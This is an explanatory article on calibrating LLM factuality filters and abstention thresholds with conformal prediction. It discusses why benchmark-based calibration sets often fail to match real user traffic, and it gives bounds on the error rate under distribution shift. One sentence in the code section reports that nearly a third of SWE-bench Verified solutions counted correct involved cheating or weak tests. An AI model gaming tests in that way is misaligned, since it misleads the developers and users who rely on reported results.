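# Representativeness of Language Model Calibration Sets Relative to Real User Traffic

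## How factuality filters and abstention rules are calibrated

Developers can reduce the share of false statements (hallucinations) in a language model's output through better training or by giving the model documents to work from, but they still will not know how often the output will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns scores on a set of examples with known answers into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, *Conformal Risk Control*, 2022). It suits language models because it makes no assumptions about how the model works inside, so a developer needs only the outputs, a score for each, and labels.

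Factuality filtering splits a response into separate claims and deletes those whose score falls below a threshold. Under an abstention rule, the system declines to answer when its confidence score for the whole answer falls below a threshold. The threshold in both cases is computed from labelled prompts and responses, which make up the calibration set.

Suppose a developer picks fifty people who have Wikipedia pages, asks a model for a short biography of each, has someone check every claim, and sets a filter's threshold so that 80% of the filtered biographies contain no false claim. The developer then installs the filter in a general assistant, where it applies the same threshold to all user traffic, meaning the prompts, with their context, that people and programs send to a deployed system. That traffic will include some requests for biographies, but also tax questions, error messages from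 code, half-sentences about a document pasted three turns earlier, and automated calls from other software.

Whether the 80% still holds there depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Cases drawn independently from a single source are exchangeable. If the calibration set is fifty requests for biographies and the new case is an error message, the assumption fails, because anyone who saw the fifty-one prompts shuffled could tell which one was new.

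### The claim filter, step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the filter that later work modifies. The developer first chooses a target error rate, α, which is the maximum share of filtered responses that may contain a false claim. With α = 0.2, at least 80% of filtered responses should contain no false claims. This is much stricter than requiring 80% of claims to be true, because a single false claim makes the whole response count as an error.

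For every question in the calibration set, the model writes an answer, and a further prompt splits that answer into small, self-contained claims. Each claim is given a score, and a human labeller marks it true or false. Mohri and Hashimoto relied most on a score that counts how many of five additional sampled answers to the same question support the claim, on the idea that well-documented facts recur across samples while inventions vary. A poor scoring method, such as the random scores they included as a baseline, does not weaken the guarantee, but less text survives the filter.

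Next the developer finds each calibration question's safe threshold, the lowest threshold at which every kept claim is true. Suppose a response has five claims that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the claims at 0.70 and 0.30 are false. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep only claims that score strictly above the threshold, so the safe threshold here is 0.70. A threshold of 0.69 would keep the false claim at 0.70. (Mohri and Hashimoto also keep a claim that scores exactly at the threshold, which makes a difference only when scores tie.) The safe threshold also removes the true claim at 0.60. If a response has no false claims, its safe threshold is at the bottom of the scale. If its highest-scoring claim is false, the safe threshold is high enough to remove every claim.

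The developer sorts the n safe thresholds, one per calibration question, and sets the filter's threshold to the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine questions and α = 0.2, ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the filter uses the eighth smallest value. If the sorted values were 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.62, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.93, the threshold would be 0.81. The filter would still let a false claim through on the question whose safe threshold is 0.93.

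A new question that nobody has labelled also has a safe threshold, although its value is unknown. The proof uses exchangeability only once, to establish that this unknown value is equally likely to take each of the n+1 places when all n+1 safe thresholds are sorted. It therefore falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration value with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α when k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. When it does, the filter's threshold is at least as high as the new question requires, and every claim that survives is true.

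With nine questions the probability is 8/10, exactly the 80% the developer asked for. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a limit on how much stricter the filter can be than necessary. If the final rewriting neither adds nor drops claims, and no two safe thresholds tie, the success rate exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1).

The same formula sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With nine questions and α = 0.05, the threshold would be the tenth smallest of nine values, which does not exist. The target error rate must be at least 1/(n+1), so a 5% target needs at least nineteen questions. A large part of the method's appeal is that it provides a guarantee with so few labels. But the formula does not account for where the questions came from, so a threshold based on carelessly collected questions looks the same as any other.

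### What the guarantee averages over

The resulting guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all prompts and calibration draws, not for each prompt or group. A filter can therefore meet it while failing often on a small group, if it rarely fails elsewhere. For example, if a filter fails on 5% of prompts in a group that makes up 90% of the total, and on 55% of the rest, its overall failure rate is 10%, which meets the guarantee at α = 0.1.

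Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, examined whether error rates were uneven across biographies. They sampled 8,516 names from Wikipedia and grouped them by how many views each page received in January 2023. Under the Mohri and Hashimoto filter, the error rate varied with the page's popularity, and responses were substantially less likely to be correct when the model's training text probably had little about the subject. Cherian and colleagues' own method offers group-wise guarantees. A change in the mix of prompts can therefore change a deployed assistant's error rate, even if the calibration set included every kind of prompt. If questions about obscure people make up a larger share of user traffic than of the calibration set, the assistant will make more errors than the overall figure suggests.

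The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a developer usually draws only one. With nine independent questions and the eighth smallest value as threshold, the filter's long-run success rate follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution if no scores tie. The mean rate is 80%, but about one draw in ten yields a threshold whose true success rate is below 63%. Mohri and Hashimoto split each set of fifty questions into halves a thousand times, calibrating on one half and measuring on the other. The measured success rates had a standard deviation of roughly 9 percentage points around the target. Part of this is measurement noise, since the rate measured on 25 questions would vary by about 8 points even under a perfect threshold with a true success rate of 80%.

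A larger calibration set reduces this scatter, but it doesn't help if the questions differ in kind from those real users ask. The two problems are easy to confuse because collecting more data seems like a solution to both.

### Abstention and conformal risk control

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to whole answers in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. In their experiments, the model answers once with randomness switched off and ten more times with it on, and the confidence score is the number of those ten answers that match the first. If the score falls below a threshold λ, the system abstains. The researchers concede that agreement between samples cannot expose a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

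To set λ they use conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues devised for any bounded measure of error that never rises as a system becomes more cautious. The rule is to choose the least abstention for which

(n · observed error + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The observed error is the number of wrong answers divided by all n calibration questions. Abstentions do not count as errors. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the left side becomes (wrong answers + 1)/100, so the rule allows up to four wrong answers.

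The added 1 counts the new question in advance as a wrong answer. In their proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues compare λ with the threshold one would choose if one also knew the new question's outcome. At that threshold, the average error over all n+1 questions is at most α. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected error is also at most α. Because λ is chosen as if the new answer were wrong, it is at least as strict as that threshold, and extra abstention never adds an error. The correction makes little difference. With 100 calibration questions, a naive rule that requires only an observed error of 5% or less allows five wrong answers, and conformal risk control allows four.

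The claim filter is a special case of this rule, in which a calibration question counts as an error if the filter lets a false claim through. With nine questions and α = 0.2, the rule requires (errors + 1)/10 ≤ 0.2. This allows one error, so the rule again selects the eighth smallest safe threshold.

When a calibration set is small, adding a few questions can sharply change how often a rule abstains, because the number of wrong answers allowed must be a whole number. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested their rule on two datasets, including Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. At α = 0.1, 15 calibration questions allow no wrong answers, and with one of their scores the rule abstained on about half of the test questions on average. Twenty calibration questions allow one wrong answer, and the rule abstained on about 12% of the test questions, roughly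 the same as with 3,200 calibration questions.

Like the filter's guarantee, this bound is an average over both calibration draws and new questions, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested variants that hold with high probability for the one calibration set a developer has. These variants need a wider safety margin, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n as in the rule above. The researchers found little difference between the two approaches on large calibration sets.

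### Errors among the questions answered

The bound covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If 5% of all questions get wrong answers, then 10% of the answers given are wrong when the system abstains on half the questions, and 25% are wrong when it abstains on four in five. The higher rate is the one that applies to people who receive an answer. The two rates were close in the Temporal Sequences test with 3,200 calibration questions because the system abstained on only 11.7% of them. It gave wrong answers to 8.2% of all questions, which is about 9.3% of the answers it gave.

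The error rate among answered questions, which a developer might naturally want to bound directly, can rise as the system becomes more cautious. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, its error rate is 10%. If it instead abstains on one of the nine questions it got right, the rate rises to one in nine, or about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule above may fail completely for losses that can rise in this way. They construct a case in which the expected error comes arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the developer chose.

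Later work addresses the problem in several ways. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that classical acceptance thresholds do not in general control the error rate among accepted answers, and describes a method called COIN that does so with high probability. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), the proof requires only that the threshold-setting procedure be stable, and a loss that never rises with caution is one way to obtain stability. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give guarantees for both the chance that the system answers and the chance that its answer is correct, and report 75% correctness among answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) treats the error rate among accepted answers as the one that safe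 deployment has to control. It tunes its thresholds on held-out data and expressly claims no conformal guarantee for them. Measuring errors among accepted answers makes a guarantee more useful to the person reading an answer, but does not change which questions the guarantee covers.

There is also a minimum amount of abstention that no scoring method can avoid. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on systems that translate questions into database queries, cites a result by Kotte that if a model without abstention errs at a rate μ above α, any method that works for every distribution must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of inputs. For μ = 0.30 and α = 0.05, this is about 26%. The formula can be derived by assuming a perfect score that abstains only on wrong answers, where α is the error rate among answered questions. Because μ depends on the questions as well as the model,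 the necessary amount of abstention rises when users ask harder questions than the calibration set contains, but the deployed system still uses the threshold chosen on that set.

### The questions behind the thresholds

Mohri and Hashimoto used the first fifty inputs from each of three public datasets. FActScore supplied names of people, and GPT-4 wrote their biographies. Natural Questions contains real Google search queries, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Temporal Sequences and TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions with short answers. Cherian and colleagues added medicine with MedLFQA, which combines four earlier sets of health questions.

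| Source | Questions | Answers from | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | 50 each from FActScore, Natural Questions and MATH | GPT-4 | The two authors, checking with Google |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | 1,000 from TriviaQA; 4,000 from Temporal Sequences | Gemini Pro | Comparison with a reference answer, by word overlap or by Gemini Pro |
| Cherian and colleagues | MedLFQA; 8,516 Wikipedia biographies | GPT-3.5-Turbo | A language model, checking against reference answers or Wikipedia passages |
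| Chen and colleagues | FActScore, MATH and Natural Questions | Mainly open models and gpt-5-nano | gpt-5-nano, with a human check of its labelling |

The method's headline results from 2024 are now of historical interest, since they describe GPT-4 as it stood that winter. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised the share of responses without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on MATH. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the starting point for biographies nearer 25%.) To reach those levels, the filter deleted around half of the claims on biographies and about a quarter on Natural Questions. On MATH, deleting about a tenth of the claims raised the share by some 15 points.

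A filter can delete every claim and still count as successful, because an empty response contains no false claims. To detect this, Chen and colleagues introduced a separate measure, the share of responses that keep at least one claim. Cherian and colleagues give the example of a question about how often a person needs the shingles vaccine. The original filter had to delete nearly the whole answer to provide a 90% guarantee. Their own method kept almost all of it, but with a guarantee of only 63%.

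Mohri and Hashimoto, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and Cherian and colleagues all tested their guarantees by randomly splitting one dataset into a calibration part and a test part, which makes the two parts exchangeable by construction. An achieved error rate near the target therefore confirms that the theorem applies and the code is correct, but it gives someone who runs an assistant no evidence about people who were never in the dataset.

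Cherian and colleagues regarded prompts that were not about health as contamination in one of the medical datasets and removed them. This is sensible for a medical benchmark, but a medical assistant open to the public will receive such prompts, and its filter will have to handle them.

### What has to match in deployment

Mohri and Hashimoto say in their conclusion that their guarantees are "restricted to a prescripted distribution P" (their spelling) and may be lost if the inputs change drastically. The word "drastically" is a guess about size, since the theorem does not cover mild changes either. How much a given change weakens the guarantee has to be measured.

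What must the distribution cover? Exchangeability applies to the whole case, and in Cherian and colleagues' notation a case consists of a prompt, a response, the claims in it and their labels. So for a calibrated threshold to carry over, four things in deployment must match the calibration set:

- the prompts
- the context
- the model configuration
- the labelling standard

Calibration prompts have to match user prompts in kind, proportion and wording. Chen and colleagues list query phrasing among the changes that can break exchangeability. Their biography requests all follow the pattern "Tell me a paragraph biography about [person]", and Cherian and colleagues used a similar template. A user who types a misspelt surname and "who was he again" wants much the same thing, but neither calibration set contains such a prompt. Even for biographies, a developer would have to check the assumption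 that the calibration prompts match those of users.

Context is everything the model receives along with the prompt, including the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached files and search results. Most of the 2024 experiments had none. Chen and colleagues gave the model reference texts but assumed a perfect retrieval system, one that always finds a text from which the answer follows. A real search component sometimes returns the wrong page, so a threshold calibrated on answers written with the right page is sometimes used on answers written without it.

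The model configuration includes the prompts and settings as well as the model. In Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, GPT-4 wrote the answer, split it into claims, scored the claims and merged those that were kept, with particular prompts and settings at each step. Changing any part of this configuration can change the scores. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) formally states the condition that any trained model involved in the loss is held fixed. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated on claims from GPT-4 can miss its target on another model's output. A developer who updates the model can keep the old calibration prompts, but has to generate new responses and pay for new labels.

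The labelling standard determines what counts as an error. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and treated subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. Their theorem works with any consistent standard, including the verdicts of an automated fact checker, so the guarantee is only as reliable as those verdicts. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as relative to the reference judgment.

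Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured how much the standard for judging answers can matter. On 100 hand-checked Temporal Sequences answers, a common word-overlap score misjudged 45 and a variant of it misjudged 13. They chose a similarity rating by Gemini Pro, with a cut-off that left 4 mistakes, and calculated that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. A measured error rate of 8.2% could therefore mean a true rate of 13%, which is above the 10% set for α. The subtitle of *Certified Against Which Oracle?* makes the same point about database queries, where labels that come from executing the query "set the reported risk".

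Users may judge responses by different standards from the labeller's. A filter calibrated on whether Wikipedia supports a claim limits how often responses contain claims that Wikipedia does not support. For questions about last week's news, that rate can be very different from how often responses are wrong.

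## What curated question sets leave out of real use

A calibration set can include only cases that someone can label, and this requirement shapes the set before anyone asks whether it resembles user traffic. People who build question sets tend to keep a question when a reference answer exists, the wording is clear, the question makes sense without an earlier conversation, and an annotator can judge a response in reasonable time. These conditions are each sensible, but together they favour questions that are easy to mark, which users have no reason to prefer.

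### How questions get into a set

The selection is clearest in biographies. FActScore includes only people with Wikipedia pages, which excludes nearly everyone a user might ask about, such as a landlord, a job candidate or a local councillor. Its requests follow a fixed template, so it also leaves out misspelt names and narrow questions about famous people, such as whether an actor ever remarried. Leaving out narrow questions probably makes the set easier, because a model can fill a whole paragraph with well-documented facts but can't choose which fact to give when a user wants a particular date.

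Natural Questions starts closer to real use, because its questions are queries that people typed into Google. But it includes only queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period and for which Google returned a Wikipedia page near the top. Annotators then set aside questions that were ambiguous or asked for an opinion. The length rule removes fragments. The rule about several users removes almost all personal questions, such as a tenant's question about their own lease, because nobody else types them. The Wikipedia rule removes most questions about prices, opening hours and faulty appliances. People also write differently for a search box than for an assistant, where they can paste in a whole lease and ask what it means.

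MedLFQA pairs health questions with long reference answers. Some of the questions came from real patients, but each stands alone. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) reports that logged conversations about health and self-care averaged 3.13 turns, tied with tutoring for the most of any common topic. A set of standalone questions cannot include cases where a later message changes the right answer to an earlier question, as may happen when a patient mentions in her third message that she is pregnant.

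Question sets drawn from chat logs are still selective. WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests, takes its queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* that over 70% of WildBench's items have a single turn and that its builders filtered the items by difficulty.

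### What people use assistants for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify about a million messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. The sample excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who were logged out, had opted out of sharing data for training, or gave their age as under 18. By June 2025, people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day, and 73% of them were unrelated to work.

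Two categories of ChatGPT messages both look like questions. "Seeking Information" covers facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the Boston Marathon's qualifying times, and is the category that Natural Questions most resembles. "Practical Guidance" covers answers fitted to the person, such as a training plan for someone at a given level of fitness. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that in June 2025 practical guidance made up 29% of messages, seeking information 24% and writing 24%. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, the user supplied a text and wanted it edited, translated or criticised. Tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of all messages, and programming 4.2%.

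OpenAI has since updated these counts in a series called Signals. Ma and colleagues compared a Signals release with 37,845 WildChat conversations whose metadata listed Australia as the country.

| Share of use | ChatGPT consumer plans (Chatterji and colleagues; topics from United Nations University) | ChatGPT worldwide (Signals, as given by Ma and colleagues) | WildChat, Australia, April 2023 to July 2025 (Ma and colleagues) |
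|---|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 27% (June 2025) | 37.3% | 61.1% |
| Asking for information or advice | 49% | 42.1% | 13.9% |
| Having the assistant produce something | 40% | 39.8% | 74.8% |
| Expressing views or feelings | 11% | 18.1% | 11.3% |
| Practical guidance | 29% (June 2025) | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Writing | 24% (June 2025) | 28.1% | 33.2% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the Australian figures may reflect a local pattern of use, though they warn against treating the comparison as a controlled one. They also took WildChat samples from four other countries, where the share of work-related conversations was 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China, all above the worldwide Signals figure. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from who used WildChat's free service, and when, rather than from anything about Australians. A developer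 who used the Australian logs as a stand-in for ChatGPT traffic would have a third as many information and advice requests as actual ChatGPT traffic contains.

Other collections are skewed differently. ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to post publicly. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, classified 19.9% of its requests as coding, nearly five times the share in ChatGPT's own traffic two years later. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Handa and colleagues that 33% of work-related Claude conversations concerned programming. They attribute the difference from ChatGPT partly to the users and partly to the fact that Handa and colleagues counted only queries that might be part of someone's job.

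The mix of uses within one service also changes over time. Over the period that Chatterji and colleagues studied, writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages to 24%, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages that involved making, analysing or finding media had reached 7.8% worldwide by the second quarter of 2026, after the release of a new image tool in April, and more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia. A calibration set that matched ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2024 would no longer have matched it a year later.

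None of these counts covers use by software. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also leaves out education products. Requests from programs that call a model directly are missing too, because they do not go through a ChatGPT account. An agent's prompt may consist mostly of file contents and the output of earlier commands, which look very different from a trivia question. Someone whose traffic comes mainly from such programs can learn very little about it from the published shares.

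### Wrong proportions, missing kinds and missing labels

A calibration set can fail to represent user traffic in three ways, each with a different remedy. It may contain the right kinds of prompt in the wrong proportions, such as too few questions about obscure people. A developer can in principle correct this by giving some calibration cases more weight. The set may also lack some kinds of prompt entirely, as a text-only set lacks photographs. Weighting cannot fix this because there are no cases to weight, so the developer has to collect some. Finally, labels may not exist because nobody can say whether a given response is true or false. Someone must then decide what counts as an error before collecting more prompts can help.

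Wrong proportions are the easiest to measure, because every question involved already has a label. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) uses *BenchHub*, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions sorted by subject and skill. The paper draws test sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, including at random and in the subject proportions of two well-known benchmarks, and repeats this 100 times with 15 open models. Changing only the mix moved a model's average accuracy by 3.4 percentage points in English and 5.0 in Korean, with maximums of 5.0 and 7.3. Of the 105 possible model pairs, 31 (29.5%) ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports. On a test put together for an English legal chatbot, a different model came first than on the general mix.

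Losing a few points of accuracy matters because target error rates are often 5% or 10%. It also raises the minimum abstention rate. At α = 0.05, a model that errs on 35% of questions instead of 30% must abstain on about 32% of them instead of 26%. The experiment reshuffled only existing benchmark questions, all of which someone had already judged easy to mark, so it could not measure the effect of prompts that no benchmark contains.

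*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared a benchmark with what users ask on the same subject. The study used 6,070 climate questions from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M (another public set of chatbot logs) and ClimateQ&A, a climate assistant for the French public, along with 3,083 questions from the ClimaQA benchmark, which language models had generated from textbooks. A language model labelled each question by topic, by what the asker wanted and by the expected form of the answer.

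Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points higher than its share of user questions, while the benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition, which users often asked about. Up to 60% of the benchmark was fact lookup, about 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Most benchmark questions called for a value, a brief statement or a choice between options, whereas users mostly wanted paragraphs and lists.

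ClimaQA was built to test graduate-level science, not to resemble the public's questions. Most calibration sets have a similar origin, since developers reuse sets built for other purposes because the labels already exist. When Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions about atmospheric science, the differences in purpose and form remained, so correcting the topic mix would leave a large part of the mismatch in place. They also propose drawing benchmark material from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, whose topics closely match those of user questions (a similarity of 82% to 86% across the three sources). The reports would supply the right subjects, but somebody would still have to write the requests for advice and for drafts.

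Their study also understates one difference, because they kept only the first message of each conversation and so couldn't measure what follow-up questions would add. They also note that people who consent to share their logs may be unusual, and that English speakers dominate the data. The comparison uses only one benchmark, but the three sources of user questions agree closely (topic similarities of 0.94 to 0.98), so the evidence about user questions is fairly solid.

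For missing kinds of prompt, the broadest evidence comes from Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. They worked from a survey of Danish workers and from Anthropic's data on four million Claude prompts, and sorted the 100 most common tasks, which accounted for just over half of all use, by the abilities each one calls for. A task could count under several. Weighted by use, the shares were as follows:

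| Ability | Share of use in the top 100 tasks | Benchmarks found |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance | 65.1% | Several, mostly coding in Python |
| Reviewing the user's work | 58.9% | None in wide use |
| Generating text or ideas | 25.5% | Two, after a search beyond developers' own reports |
| Retrieving information | 16.6% | Many |
| Summarising | 16.6% | Two |
| Structuring data | 4.0% | None in wide use |

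Information retrieval has the most benchmarks and supplies most of the questions in the conformal papers' calibration sets, but it is relevant to only a sixth of this use. Reviewing someone's work is relevant to more than half, yet it had no widely used benchmark. The exact percentages may be off, because Miller and Tang assigned the abilities by hand, using example prompts they wrote themselves, and because programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users. With ChatGPT's mix, technical assistance would surely rank lower. Reviewing would probably still rank high, because many writing messages ask for changes to the user's own text.

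Part of the reason nobody has built the missing benchmark is that reviewing tasks often have no reference answer. Miller and Tang give two examples of reviewing, correcting mathematics homework and commenting on the tone of an email, and only the first can be checked against an answer key.

### Requests without a true-or-false answer

If a user asks for a bedtime story, a gentler version of a complaint, or an opinion on whether to leave a job, "false" may have no agreed meaning. A factuality bound is then undefined for that response, and it cannot be corrected as an inaccurate bound could be, because there are no labels to check it against.

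A single response often contains both claims that can be checked and content that cannot. A training plan mixes advice ("take Fridays off") with claims that an expert could check ("this dose of caffeine is safe"). A summary makes no claims of its own, but an annotator can compare it with the original. Code may call a function that does not exist. A cover letter can contain an invented qualification, although only the applicant would know. A filter could be useful on the checkable parts of all these responses. But the calibration formula requires one safe threshold from every response, so the developer has to choose a convention for the parts that cannot be checked.

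Suppose a developer counts unverifiable claims as errors, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, and a user asks for a story about a dragon that lands in Lisbon. Every additional sample will include the dragon because the user asked for it, so the claim that a dragon landed in Lisbon gets the highest possible agreement score but counts as false. The only safe threshold for this response is one that deletes everything. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the filter uses the ninetieth smallest safe threshold, so ten such stories would raise the filter's threshold to the maximum. It would then delete practically all text, including correct answers to factual questions.

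The opposite convention counts a response with no checkable claims as a success, which weakens the guarantee for factual questions. With the same 99 cases and α = 0.1, the filter may fail on nine of them. If all 99 are factual questions, the error rate is about 9%. If 59 are stories and drafts that succeed automatically, all nine failures can fall among the remaining 40, an error rate of 22.5% on factual questions. A more representative calibration set would therefore make the filter laxer for factual questions, with no change in the model or in α.

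The remaining option is exclusion, in which the developer limits the guarantee to requests for facts, calibrates on those, and promises nothing about the rest. This is the most honest of the three options and, in my view, the only one a user could make sense of, but it requires a classifier to sort live traffic, and the classifier makes mistakes. When Ma and colleagues had a language model assign work-related conversations to standard work activities, the largest category was "unclear", at 18.7%. BenchHub's classifier labeled the subject correctly for 87% of benchmark questions, which are tidier than most of what users type. Requests that the classifier wrongly lets through would get a guarantee calibrated on other kinds of requests.

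### Bounding other kinds of error

Conformal risk control needs only a bounded loss that never increases as the system is made more cautious. The loss need not measure truth, so a developer could bound failed tests for code, complaints for drafts, or harm for advice. This may well be the best approach for some traffic, but every substitute for truth needs labels, and each brings its own selection problem.

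Code is the most promising case. Running a test takes little effort and gives a clear result, and withholding code never adds a failed test. The calibration set would need requests that come with tests and the surrounding project needed to run them. Most people who paste an error message into a chat window supply neither, so a set restricted to well-tested projects would again favour requests that are easy to mark. Bad code can also pass tests. Miller and Tang cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which nearly a third of the solutions counted as correct involved cheating or weak tests. At that rate, a guaranteed pass rate of 90% would mean only about 60% of solutions were sound.

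User error reports would cover every kind of request, including stories. To use them, a developer has to know what share of errors users report. If users flag one wrong answer in ten, 20% of answers could be wrong even when the flagged share is kept to 2%. The reporting rate is also likely to be lowest for the errors that factuality filters are meant to catch, because someone who needs to ask for a dosage is unlikely to recognize an invented one.

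Li and colleagues use a subtler signal, the follow-up messages in which users ask for changes. A reply such as "shorter, and in British spelling" shows what the first response lacked. From 4.8 million WildChat conversations, they built a benchmark of 12,000 exchanges with 34,876 expectations drawn from such messages. GPT-4o then scored how well a new response to the original request met each expectation, from 1 to 5. On a sample of 283 expectations, its scores agreed substantially with those of four human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.626, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best of the six models tested, also GPT-4o, averaged 2.72. These models are now old, so the average itself is of little interest, but the scoring method does not depend on them.

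Such a score can be converted into a loss between 0 and 1, for instance (5 − score)/4, which puts the 2.72 at 0.57. But a refusal also fails to meet the expectation of a user who wanted a shorter email. If a refusal counts as the worst outcome, abstaining can never reduce the loss, so adjusting the abstention threshold cannot lower it. The developer would have to decide how much less bad a refusal is than a poor draft, and the resulting guarantee would depend on that choice. Li and colleagues could also use only conversations in which the user wrote back with something clear and actionable, so their data exclude people who gave up and closed the window.

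Many people would most like to bound the rate of harmful responses, particularly in medical or emotional advice. This requires a written standard that annotators apply consistently. It also requires far more labelled cases than bounding factual errors does, because the tolerable rate of serious harm is much lower. To limit harmful responses to one in a thousand, the rule for conformal risk control requires at least 999 labelled cases, even if none of the responses is harmful. Those cases would have to come from conversations in which harm might occur, and an annotator reading the transcript will usually not know what the person did next.

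## How the error rate moves when users differ from the calibration set

Suppose a filter fails on 5% of common questions and 30% of rare ones, and its calibration set is 80% common questions and 20% rare ones. Its average error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, which just meets a target of α = 0.1. If 60% of users' questions are rare, the same threshold gives an error rate of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. The overall error rate doubles even though the filter's error rate on each kind of question is unchanged.

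A developer can find the shares in this sum by sorting prompts, without labels. The 5% and 30% error rates come from labelled calibration cases, and they apply to traffic only if users' rare questions are no harder than the ones in the set. If the filter fails on 40% of users' rare questions instead of 30%, the error rate in traffic is 26%.

### Two limits on the error rate

A developer who doesn't know where a filter's errors fall can still put a ceiling on them. One ceiling uses the total variation distance, d, between the calibration distribution and user traffic. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A filter failure is one such event, so its probability in traffic can exceed its probability under the calibration distribution by at most d:

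error in traffic ≤ α + d.

The other ceiling uses the density ratio, which is how much more often a kind of case occurs in traffic than in the calibration set. If this ratio never exceeds B, each kind of case contributes at most B times as much to the error rate as before, and adding up the kinds gives

error in traffic ≤ B · α.

Here a case means the prompt, its context, the response and the labels together. If the developer compares only prompts, both limits hold only if the error rate within each kind of prompt also stays the same.

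In the example, rare questions gain 40 percentage points, so d = 0.4, and they become three times as frequent, so B = 3. Other mixes give these figures:

| Rare questions in traffic | Actual error rate | α + d | B · α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 30% | 90% | 50% |

The limits are loose because they allow for the worst possible spread of errors. The error rate would equal B · α if the filter never failed on common questions and failed on half of the rare ones. The rate would still be 10% on the calibration set, but 30% when rare questions make up 60% of traffic. The error rate would reach α + d only if questions on which the filter always fails grew from 10% of the calibration set to 50% of traffic, and the filter never failed on any others.

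Under the density-ratio limit, a developer who is confident that B is at most 3 can keep the error rate in traffic within 10% by calibrating at α = 1/30 instead of 1/10. This takes at least 29 calibration questions, and the stricter threshold deletes more text. When d = 0.4, the total variation limit cannot guarantee an error rate within 10%, however low α is.

The total variation limit is more useful than the limit based on B when the calibration set has almost none of some kind of prompt. If legal questions make up 0.1% of the set and 5% of traffic, B is 50 and its limit is 500%, which is meaningless for an error rate. But d is only about 0.05 if everything else stays in proportion, so the total variation limit shows that the error rate is at most about 15%. If the set has no legal questions at all, B is infinite, but the total variation limit barely changes.

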